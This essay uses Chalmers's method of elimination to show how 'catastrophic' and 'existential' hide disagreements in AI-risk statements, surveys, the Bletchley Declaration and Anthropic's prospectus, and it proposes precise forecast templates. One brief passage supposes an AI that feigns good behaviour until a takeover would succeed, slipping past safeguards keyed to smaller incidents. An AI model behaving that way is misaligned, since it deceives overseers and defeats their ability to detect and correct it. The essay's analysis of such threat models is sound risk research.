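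A dispute is verbal if the parties agree on the relevant facts and differ only over how to describe them. David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) takes an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them. Two people who know exactly where the man and the squirrel went can still disagree about whether the man went round the squirrel. He did if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to one side, then behind it, because the squirrel faced him the whole time.

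According to Chalmers, a dispute over a sentence is verbal if it arises entirely because the parties disagree about the meaning of one of the sentence's terms. People often can't define the terms they use, so he proposes a test that doesn't rely on definitions, the method of elimination. The parties stop using the disputed term and look for a part of their disagreement they can still state. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about something other than words. Otherwise, it was probably only verbal.

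Suppose two people argue about whether O.J. Simpson is a murderer. If they stop using the word "murderer", they may still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife. But if two people argue about whether Pluto is a planet and then stop using "planet", they may have nothing left to argue about.

When two sides define a term differently, Chalmers suggests replacing it with two new terms, such as "freedom₁" and "freedom₂", and asking both sides about each. If a replacement is also unclear, they can stop using that one too. Defining "catastrophic" as "existential" is therefore not enough, because "existential" also needs explaining.

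The test can fail for a few very basic terms. If a language's only moral word were "good", people who stopped using that word could no longer state a real moral disagreement. "Catastrophic" is easier to replace, because people can talk about deaths, dollar losses and dates instead.

Chalmers uses "(mere) verbal agreement" for cases where people seem to agree on a sentence partly or wholly because they disagree about what one of its terms means. He mentions it in only one sentence and doesn't describe a test for it, but the method of elimination is easy to adapt by banning the term and seeing whether a disagreement appears.

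### Two experts who both say 10%

Imagine that Asha and Ben, two experts on a panel, each put the catastrophic risk from AI by 2050 at 10%. Their estimates match, but Asha means an incident in which AI kills more than 50 people, and Ben means human extinction. To compare their views, the moderator drops the word "catastrophic" and asks both of them how likely each outcome is.

| Outcome by 2050 | Asha | Ben | Ben ÷ Asha |
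|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 50 people in one incident | 10% | 60% | 6 |
| AI kills everyone | 0.1% | 10% | 100 |

Asha's 10% estimate is for a deadly incident, while Ben's is for extinction. Ben thinks a deadly incident is six times as likely as Asha does, and extinction 100 times as likely. Of the futures that contain a deadly incident, Asha expects 1% to end in extinction, while Ben expects about 17%.

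The numbers are invented, but almost any others would also reveal a disagreement. If AI killed everyone, at least one incident would almost certainly kill more than 50 people. Ben's probability of a deadly incident must therefore be at least 10%, and Asha's probability of extinction must be at most 10%. They could agree on both outcomes only if they both thought that AI would either kill everyone or never kill more than 50 people at once. Hardly anyone believes that, so knowing what each of them means is enough to show that they disagree, without more numbers.

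The disagreement would matter as soon as the panel discussed what to do. Asha might be satisfied with incident reports and better security, while Ben might want companies to stop building more powerful models. Each might find the other's conclusion strange, since both had agreed on a 10% risk.

Chalmers's account also covers people who intend to use a word as everyone else does but are mistaken about its meaning. Suppose Asha and Ben both say they mean "catastrophic risk" as California law defines it, but Ben wrongly thinks the legal term means extinction. They have arguably made the same claim, but Ben's 10% is really his estimate of the risk of extinction, so their agreement still depends on a misunderstanding about a word. This could easily happen with "severe harm", for which OpenAI has two definitions of its own.

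Whether two people agree about a risk or only about the wording depends on what each of them means. If Ben had also meant more than 50 deaths, he and Asha would have agreed about that risk. We can say that real experts meant different outcomes only if their own words show it. Otherwise, we know only that nobody has tested their agreement.

### The 2023 statement on extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called it a global priority to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI", and put this risk in the same group as pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it at first, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

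The statement specifies extinction, so it leaves less room for confusion than a warning about "catastrophe". Yet the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had signed it, wrote on his blog a few days later that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He thought the risk was similar to that of pandemics and nuclear war, serious but "not something to panic over", and had believed that the statement said the same.

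Hinton and Schneier signed the same statement on extinction from AI, but they disagree about whether AI might kill every human. Hinton has put the probability at 10% to 20%, while Schneier rejected the idea that AI posed such a risk. They agreed that governments should take the dangers of AI seriously, but their agreement about extinction was only verbal.

Schneier's reading is understandable, because most people who worry about pandemics and nuclear war don't expect either to kill everyone. A reader who focuses on the comparison to them could take the statement to be about very large disasters in general, but only by reading "extinction" loosely.

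Other signatories may not have shared his interpretation. In July 2023 Bengio told the Australian broadcaster ABC that he put the probability of a "catastrophic" outcome at around 20%. He had signed a statement about extinction, and although "catastrophic" is a vaguer word, he might have meant extinction both times.

The signatories' different probabilities don't show that they mean different things either, because the statement doesn't include a probability. Someone who thinks there is only a 0.1% chance that AI kills everyone could still consider reducing that risk a global priority, since the expected death toll would be about 8 million. That person and Hinton could sign for the same reason and mean the same thing.

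### The Bletchley Declaration

The Bletchley Declaration is harder to test because it doesn't define "catastrophic". The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed it in November 2023 at the first international AI safety summit. It acknowledges the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models and expresses particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, but it doesn't mention extinction.

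American and EU laws don't show what either delegation meant by "catastrophic harm" at Bletchley. They define related but different terms, and the EU had not yet adopted its AI Act when it signed the Declaration.

The agreement might also be real even if the delegations had different outcomes in mind. One government might have been thinking of 1,000 deaths and another of a billion, but if each accepted that AI could cause both, they would still agree after the word "catastrophic" was banned. The Declaration only requires its signatories to think that such harm is possible, and it is much easier for people to agree that several disasters are possible than to agree on how likely each one is. This explanation doesn't work for Asha and Ben, because each of them gave a specific probability.

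### Why Field's 78% is not a forecast

Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that 78% agreed or strongly agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". But experts' values of p(doom) vary enormously. Field cites the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero.

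The 78% may have used "catastrophic" in the same way, disagreed about the probability, and still agreed that researchers should be concerned. Two engineers might put the chance that a certain bridge collapses at one in a thousand and one in a million, but both think that bridge designers should worry about collapses. To find out what the respondents meant, a survey would need to ask them which outcomes they considered catastrophic.

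Field found that the experts' answers fell into two groups: one saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as keeping themselves running. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

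This suggests that some of the disagreement comes from which arguments people know, rather than from how they define catastrophe. It doesn't show that learning the arguments would make the unconcerned experts worry, because people who were already worried about AI may have read more about it as a result.

### What Amodei's probability refers to

In a 2023 podcast interview, Dario Amodei gave a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". He included failures of the AI itself, misuse by people or governments, conflicts that AI causes, and a society that can't cope with the technology. More recently, he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". However, the Fortune article *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) gives his 10% to 25% as the probability that AI "destroys humanity".

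This is narrower than the outcome Amodei described in 2023. If AI led to a war that killed 500 million people, something would have gone catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, but humanity would not have been destroyed. Assuming Amodei counts extinction as one such disaster, his probability of extinction can't be higher than his probability of all such disasters, and it could be much lower.

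In a September 2026 passage quoted by the website The State of AI, Amodei's colleague Evan Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". The "we" applies to the belief that AI could do this, but the estimate of over 10% within the next decade is Hubinger's own, so it can't be attributed to Anthropic or Amodei.

We can't tell from their wording whether Amodei and Hubinger agree, even though they seem to give similar numbers for the same thing. Both might think there is a 12% chance of extinction and a 25% chance of any civilisation-scale disaster. Or Amodei might put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and expect almost all the danger to come from disasters that humanity would survive.

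Journalists can also change which outcome is being described. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) correctly reported that Hubinger's estimate was about human extinction. But the article's imagined warning from Anthropic to investors included the phrase "we might cause the end of civilization". Civilisation could end while hundreds of millions of people survived. The line was partly a joke about the difficult job facing Anthropic's lawyers, who soon had to choose the actual wording.

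### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering, its first sale of shares on the stock market. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The risk section has almost 70,000 words, more than four times as many as Meta used when it went public, according to figures in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. One of the warnings is that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

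Fortune changed this to "human extinction" in its page title and "the end of humanity" in the headline above the article. Many investors would probably also take "existential" to mean extinction, as American law does, but Bostrom uses the word more broadly, and "catastrophic" is broader still. The passages that Mills and CBS News quote don't include the word "extinction" or an estimate of how many people might die. The headlines therefore present the most extreme reading of Anthropic's phrase as what the company wrote.

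The original sentence is also more cautious than most of the coverage suggests. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, Anthropic wrote that concerns about these risks have been raised within the company and by other researchers, regulators, policymakers and industry participants. Anthropic does not state there how likely it thinks the disaster is. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the blogger thezvi complains that it mentions existential risk "briefly only in the passive voice".

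The people in that list may not all be worried about the same disaster. A policymaker might be thinking of incidents just large enough to count under SB 53, while Hubinger is worried about extinction. Anthropic can truthfully report that both are worried about "catastrophic or existential risks". The statement is accurate because of the "or", but an investor can't tell from it how many of those people are worried about extinction.

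The press also reported the conditions attached to the warning differently. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* explained that the risks arise if people misuse, replicate or weaponise AI systems, or let them operate with a high degree of autonomy. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*, about a draft leaked in September, said the company's technology "poses" existential risks. This sounds more definite than "could pose" but means nearly the same thing.

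Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, may have "sufficient capacity or expertise" to insure it against a catastrophic AI incident. If the problem is capacity, Anthropic must have in mind a loss far larger than SB 53's threshold of $1 billion, because insurers around the world have paid out more than $100 billion for natural disasters in a single year. But the problem might instead be expertise, since insurers have little experience of AI and may not know what to charge. Nolan ends the quotation after "capacity", which makes the sentence seem to be only about the size of the loss.

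The phrase "to humanity" is another clue, because it probably refers to disasters on a world scale, though it doesn't specify how many people would survive them. People wouldn't normally use it for an accident with 51 victims, so it would be a mistake to apply the 50-casualty threshold from Anthropic's draft bill to the prospectus, even though Anthropic wrote both.

Companies can face lawsuits if they fail to warn investors about an important danger, so they have good reason to include unlikely ones among their risk factors. Jay Ritter, an expert on IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Anthropic's warning shows that the company thought investors should know about the danger, but not that its directors share Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. The October wording may change before the shares go on sale, since Fortune reported an updated filing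 on 2 November.

### Quarrels between people whose forecasts match

The same confusion over words can make people quarrel when they agree. Suppose a third expert, Dev, joins Asha and Ben on the panel and says that the catastrophic risk from AI is only 0.1%, by which he means the risk of extinction. Asha, who has just said 10%, accuses him of complacency, and he accuses her of alarmism. When the moderator bans the word "catastrophic", Dev and Asha give the same estimates: a 10% chance of an incident with more than 50 deaths and a 0.1% chance of extinction. Asha's real disagreement is with Ben, though the two had seemed to agree.

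Schneier's signature on the 2023 statement shows how this could happen outside an invented panel. A critic might have refused to sign because they thought AI poses serious dangers but no risk of extinction. That critic would agree with Schneier about the danger, and any argument between them over the statement would mostly be about how to read it.

On the day countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, used "existential" in two ways in a speech in London. She accepted that some threats from AI "could endanger the very existence of humanity". She also argued that other harms feel existential to the people they affect, and asked "Is that not existential for him?" about an elderly man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm.

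In Bostrom's sense, one man's loss of insurance is not an existential risk. This doesn't contradict any of Harris's predictions, since she never claimed that the algorithm endangered humanity. The dispute is only partly about the meaning of a word, because without the word "existential" the two sides would still disagree about priorities, namely how much attention governments should give to present harms compared with future ones.

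It may still matter who gets to use the word. Chalmers points out that calling something "torture" or "terrorism" changes how people respond to it. "Existential" has some of the same effect, and Harris was asking her audience to treat present harms as seriously as the threats that usually get that label.

Mills and thezvi also appear to disagree about Anthropic's prospectus. Mills calls it "an unusually candid warning", while thezvi thinks Anthropic is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Mills is comparing it with other companies' filings, and by that standard it is extreme. thezvi seems to be comparing it with the danger he thinks exists. Both views can be correct, because a warning can be unusually strong for a prospectus and still understate the danger as he sees it. If they disagree about anything more, it is probably how great the danger is.

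### LeCun and Yampolskiy really do disagree

Most disputes about existential risk from AI seem to be about more than words. The best evidence is *Why They Disagree* (2026), first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026. Koçak, Puranam and Truong studied what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI between April 2018 and March 2026. They used AI models to break each guest's argument into five kinds of premise: current facts, forecasts, beliefs about cause and effect, definitions and values. They then used the models to look for contradictions between the premises of optimists and pessimists, even if the guests had never met.

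One comparison examines the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy, who both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. LeCun thinks superintelligence will emerge gradually and people can develop defences as new dangers appear. For example, he expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages from other AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep improving and eventually modify themselves. He argues that to guarantee safety, people would have to write the most complex software ever made and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more.

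Koçak and colleagues trace the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy to three basic differences. The first is a forecast about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. The second is a causal question about whether a large number of well-behaved AI systems could make a disaster recoverable. The third is about the historical record. LeCun argues that people have always found defences against new technologies, but Yampolskiy replies that this is no comfort when a single failure could be final. Koçak and colleagues also found four other differences, all of which would disappear if the two agreed on how quickly AI will improve.

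A small part of their dispute may also be about words. LeCun concludes that the risks are manageable, while Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. Both could be right, because people manage many risks that they can't eliminate, such as plane crashes. If they stopped using words like "safe" and "control", they might agree that some AI systems will fail. But they would still disagree about whether humanity would survive the worst failure, which is enough to explain why LeCun puts the risk near zero and Yampolskiy puts it near 100%.

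The wider results are similar. For existential risk, beliefs about cause and effect accounted for 40.1% of the basic differences between optimists and pessimists, forecasts for 25.7%, current facts for 19% and values for 11.1%. That leaves only about 4% for definitions, which should have had a much larger share if most of the arguments were about the meaning of "existential risk".

The 4% could be too low, however. Across all topics, guests left about 40% of their definitions unstated, so the AI models had to infer them. If two people used "catastrophe" differently and neither explained it, a model could miss the difference. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. This suggests the models reported the arguments correctly, but it is weaker evidence that they correctly identified why two arguments differed.

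In the same analysis, 18% of the pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk didn't contradict each other. The proportion was about 63% for jobs and about 74% for AI's effects on human relationships. The compatible pairs resemble the quarrel between Asha and Dev, but they don't prove that the speakers' forecasts matched. An optimist who thinks AI will cure diseases and a pessimist who thinks it may escape human control can both be right, yet give very different probabilities of disaster.

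The study is weaker evidence about experts who use the same words but mean different things, because it paired only optimists with pessimists. It would never have paired two pessimists who, like Asha and Ben, both warned of catastrophe but meant different outcomes. A low share of disputes over definitions between opponents is therefore compatible with a good deal of confusion among people who think they are on the same side.

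The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project on sceptics and worried experts provides stronger evidence that many disputes are about more than wording. The researchers gave both groups the same precise definition of existential catastrophe, and the groups' estimates were still far apart.

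## Should vague shared terms be kept or replaced?

People who mean different disasters by "catastrophic" may still want the same law. If they have to say which disasters they mean, they may discover how little else they agree on and stop working together.

### Backing one policy for different reasons

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an agreement "incompletely theorized" when people accept the same result without agreeing on the principle behind it. He writes that people in legal disputes look for an outcome they can all accept and explain it no more deeply than the case requires. If they disagree about something abstract, they move to something more particular. Sunstein considers this an important source of social stability.

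Suppose two senators vote for a rule that AI companies must protect their models from thieves. One worries that a terrorist could use a stolen model to kill 60 people, and the other worries that a stolen model could escape all control and kill everyone. They can support the same rule without agreeing on how likely either disaster is.

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applies the idea to AI policy, where researchers are split between those who focus on present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who focus on much more capable AI in the future. It recommends incompletely theorized agreements when people need to act soon and are unlikely to settle their underlying disagreement in time. For example, both camps might support limits on publishing research that others could misuse. Both might also oppose AI that lets the authorities control what people see and believe, one because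 it worries about surveillance today and the other because it worries that a generation could use such technology to impose its values on all later ones.

Stix and Maas also give historical examples. In 2003, a public quarrel between the nanotechnology experts Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced their field to a caricature, and researchers missed a chance to influence policy together. The scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s stayed united on concrete goals and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. A few selected cases can't show that unity usually succeeds, but the missile example fits Sunstein's theory well because the scientists agreed on a specific policy.

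Some safeguards also work against both small and large disasters. Stix and Maas cite Seth Baum's point that measures to protect society from long-term catastrophes often have near-term benefits too. For example, a power supply of its own and a large stock of medicine prepare a hospital better for both a local cyberattack and a worldwide pandemic, so its managers can invest in them without deciding which of the two they mean by "catastrophe".

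### Why a shared word is not enough

Sunstein's theory is a better defence of unstated reasons than of vague words. His 1995 account is about agreement on particulars, and "catastrophic risk" is an abstraction. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) also covers agreements on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech", which help people with very different beliefs write a constitution together. The Bletchley Declaration's "catastrophic harm" is more like one of those phrases. However, no court is working out what the Declaration's signatories must prevent, as judges can do over many years for "freedom of speech".

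Stix and Maas also warn that a badly drafted agreement may contain only a principle such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which is too broad to act on. They call this a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario", because people stop discussing their differences and still don't get a policy. They add that even a good agreement may break down unexpectedly as AI changes, since nobody has established its limits. And if two camps agree too quickly on one policy, they may never have the conversation that would have led both to prefer another.

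A shared word can also hide that a safety measure is too narrow. A company could prevent every incident with more than 50 deaths and do nothing about a slow, permanent loss of human control, which may involve no such incident. An AI system planning a sudden takeover might behave well until it was likely to succeed, so safeguards that depend on noticing smaller disasters first might never be triggered.

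Vague words also let speakers retreat to a weaker claim. A campaigner might tell an audience that AI poses a catastrophic risk, knowing that most of them will think of the end of humanity. When a critic objects, the campaigner says that a cyberattack could easily cause $1 billion of damage, then goes back to talking about the end of humanity once the critic has left. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this tactic after the motte-and-bailey castle, whose owners lived in a comfortable courtyard and withdrew to a tower when attacked. Companies can also exploit the ambiguity to make a risk sound smaller. If a company's staff are worried about extinction but its documents mention only "catastrophic risk", a reader may think of something like a plane crash.

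### Reporting incidents and halting models

No poll seems to have asked whether people still support a measure against catastrophic AI risk once they know which catastrophe it is meant to address. But we can work out who would have reason to support it. Asha, from the panel in the previous section, mainly expects deadly incidents that humanity survives, and Ben is worried about extinction. Suppose the panel also includes Cleo, who thinks people will gradually and permanently lose their influence over companies and governments.

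All three have some reason to support incident reporting. Asha wants engineers to learn from each accident before the next one. Ben sees a model escaping its developer's control as a warning, even if nobody is hurt. Cleo benefits least, because a ministry letting AI make one more kind of decision doesn't count as an "incident". But reporting takes little effort, and she has no reason to oppose it.

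They would disagree about what companies should report. Asha might be satisfied with SB 53, under which a loss of control is generally reportable only if it causes death or injury. Ben would also want reports of cases where nobody was hurt. Cleo would prefer regular figures on how many important decisions people can still overturn. They could resolve much of this by adding to the list of what companies report, since Asha would lose little by accepting Ben's additions. Their agreement is therefore likely to last even after each of them names a disaster.

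A power to halt a model is harder to agree on. Asha wants officials to be able to suspend a model with a dangerous flaw until its developer has fixed it, which might take a few months. Ben worries about models that companies haven't released or even finished training. Suspending one of them would do little good if its rivals kept improving, so he might want to stop all training above a certain level of ability for many years. Asha would probably think this out of proportion to the accidents she expects.

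Cleo might not know which model to halt. If thousands of companies have handed their decisions to AI and officials suspend one model, the companies can switch to another. Someone who fears a permanent dictatorship might even oppose giving officials the power to suspend models, because a government that could turn off every AI system except its own would be harder to resist. This person could have been counted as a supporter of action against catastrophic risk until someone specified which outcome the action was meant to prevent.

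Asha and Ben could still agree on a law that let officials suspend one model for 90 days. This would be a useful kind of incompletely theorized agreement, because the law would say exactly what officials could do. But Ben would see it as a first step, while Asha might think the work was finished. If they never discussed this difference, the legislature could lose interest in the subject after passing a measure that does little to prevent extinction.

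### What the public understands

No published experiment seems to have tested what the public or policymakers take "catastrophic", "existential" and "extinction" to mean in discussions of AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes public understanding of existential risk from advanced AI as "an emerging area of study". *Experiments to test EA longtermist framings and branding*, a proposal on the funding website Manifund, included asking people what they associated with terms such as "existential risk" and checking for systematic misunderstandings. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others.

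In one of the pilot studies reported in *Testing framings of EA and longtermism*, the research organisation Rethink Priorities tested how much people like such terms. About 2,100 American adults rated several ideas on a seven-point scale. One group saw only names, such as "Existential Risk Reduction", another saw only descriptions, and a third saw both. People generally liked the names less when they had no description, mainly because more of them gave neutral answers. The researchers suggest that the names may have been unclear. "Existential Risk Reduction" and "Global Catastrophic Risk Reduction" had the same description, so the study can't show whether people know the difference between the two terms.

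Survey questions often use only one meaning of a vague term. Rethink Priorities (2024) surveyed 1,452 adults in Great Britain about existential risks, but the key question was what might cause human extinction within 100 years. Respondents who worried most about a permanent dictatorship had no way to report that. The questionnaire in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction in the next decade or two, and then how great the impact would be, on a scale from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". "Catastrophic" is the worst answer on that scale, while SB 53 also applies the word to much smaller disasters.

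*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to see which might persuade them to take action. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential, and messages about existential risk came last in every demographic group. The paper suggests this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These results provide little evidence about whether people understand the words, since a person can know exactly what "extinction" means and still think it too unlikely to campaign about.

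### Naming the endpoint

One way to make claims about AI catastrophe more precise is to give a separate probability for each outcome. In October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki proposed three endpoints: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent human disempowerment. They also separate disasters on the scale of civilisation from the endpoints that may follow, because humanity could recover from such a disaster or lose control without one. In simpler notation, their formula for the total probability of an existential outcome is:

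total = *p* × (1 − *q*) + *g*

Here *p* is the probability of a civilisation-scale AI disaster, *q* is the probability of avoiding all three endpoints if such a disaster happens, and *g* is the probability of reaching an endpoint without one.

Suppose *p* is 10%, *q* is 80% and *g* is 3%. The total is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.03, or 5%. Someone who considered only disasters would report 2% and miss more than half of the risk. A policy that halved the chance of a disaster would reduce the total only to 4% if *q* and *g* stayed the same. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that *q* might change, because a policy could prevent the milder disasters and leave the worst ones.

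The probabilities of the three endpoints can't be added because the endpoints overlap. Suppose there is a 3% chance of extinction and a 5% chance that humanity permanently loses all meaningful influence, with extinction counted as one way of losing it. The chance that at least one of these happens is 5%, not 8%.

This proposal is a clear improvement on "existential risk" for anyone who wants to know whether a speaker expects people to survive. Some vagueness remains, because Sienicki and Sienicki don't set a threshold for how much influence is "meaningful" or how much of civilisation is "sufficient". Permanence is also hard to establish, since a society that hasn't recovered after 200 years might do so in the next 200. An attack that kills 5,000 people doesn't fit any of the three endpoints, so a legislator would need another category for it.

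### Rating risks on several dimensions

Instead of dividing risks by outcome, Ze Shen Chin rates them on seven dimensions in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. The ratings cover:

- whether anyone intends the harm
- whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful
- whether the danger comes from people, AI or both
- whether one agent or several are involved
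- whether the harm follows from a simple chain of causes
- whether it spreads to people outside the activity
- whether it is a direct or a knock-on effect

Chin rates weapons misuse as intentional, for example, with a capable model and a direct path to harm.

The ratings help in choosing safeguards. For example, a company can check its customers' identities to prevent deliberate misuse, but needs to study past failures to prevent accidents. However, none of the seven dimensions measures how many people die or whether humanity recovers. An attack that killed 60 people could have the same seven ratings as one that killed six billion. Chin defines "catastrophic" separately and gives several million deaths as an example. Other researchers Chin cites do include severity, reversibility and timeframe among their dimensions.

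### A template for a forecast

The simplest repair may be to ask anyone who gives a probability of catastrophe to fill in six blanks: outcome, size, permanence, cause, date and probability. On the panel, Asha and Ben each said, in effect, "The catastrophic risk from AI by 2050 is 10%." Their completed templates might look like this:

| | Asha | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Deaths in a single incident | Human extinction |
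| Size | More than 50 people | Everyone |
| Permanence | Humanity may recover | Permanent |
| Cause | Misuse of AI, an accident or loss of control | Misuse of AI, an accident or loss of control |
| Date | Before the end of 2050 | Before the end of 2050 |
| Probability | 10% | 10% |

Ben could then say, "I think there is a 10% chance that AI will kill every human before the end of 2050, whether through misuse, an accident or loss of control." If he counted only loss of control, he might say 8%. He would also find it harder to retreat to a weaker claim, because a cyberattack that cost $1 billion would clearly not count.

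Cleo would find the template harder to fill in because she doesn't measure her catastrophe in deaths. She could write that no election, strike or court case can change what the most powerful AI systems do, and that people have no realistic way to regain that power. Her description is still open to interpretation, but the others can at least ask whether a particular future would count.

Some forecasts also need a condition, such as "if nobody adds further safeguards". Sienicki and Sienicki think a probability of extinction is informative only if it has a time horizon, a definition of the endpoint, assumptions about how people will use AI, and evidence behind it (which a template can't supply).

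### What precision costs

The most obvious drawback is length. Ben's new sentence is three times as long as the old one, and a journalist may shorten it to "10% risk of catastrophe" anyway.

New technical terms may also make people pay less attention. *Should We Change the Term We Use for "Climate Change"?* compared how 5,137 American residents reacted to different names for the problem. It recommends keeping "climate change" and "global warming", because the public may respond less to unfamiliar terms. This is probably a reason to avoid inventing more jargon about AI, but it is a weaker objection to a phrase like "kill every human", which is more familiar than "existential catastrophe".

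The results from Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that campaigners who name extinction may attract fewer supporters than those who talk about jobs. That could matter a great deal to a campaign, but it would be misleading to win people over with the vaguer word if the campaigners meant extinction. Another common worry is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three experiments that political scientists at the University of Zurich ran with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk did not distract people from the present harms. Years of campaigning could have a different effect from a few headlines,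 but on this evidence the distraction seems small.

Precise definitions can also mislead in ways that vague ones don't. A forecast about disasters that kill at least 800 million people doesn't cover one that kills 700 million, so forecasters may need to give probabilities for several death tolls. Naming a cause can make a disaster seem more likely, as it did in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with the earthquake and the flood. Forecasters could reduce this effect by estimating the total probability first and then dividing it among causes.

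For diplomats, the main risk of replacing vague terms may be losing the agreement itself. If the countries at Bletchley had first had to settle how many deaths make a catastrophe, they might not have agreed on a declaration. A vague text can be worth having if it brings governments back for another meeting, but it is much less useful to an official who has to decide whether the law allows her to suspend a particular model.
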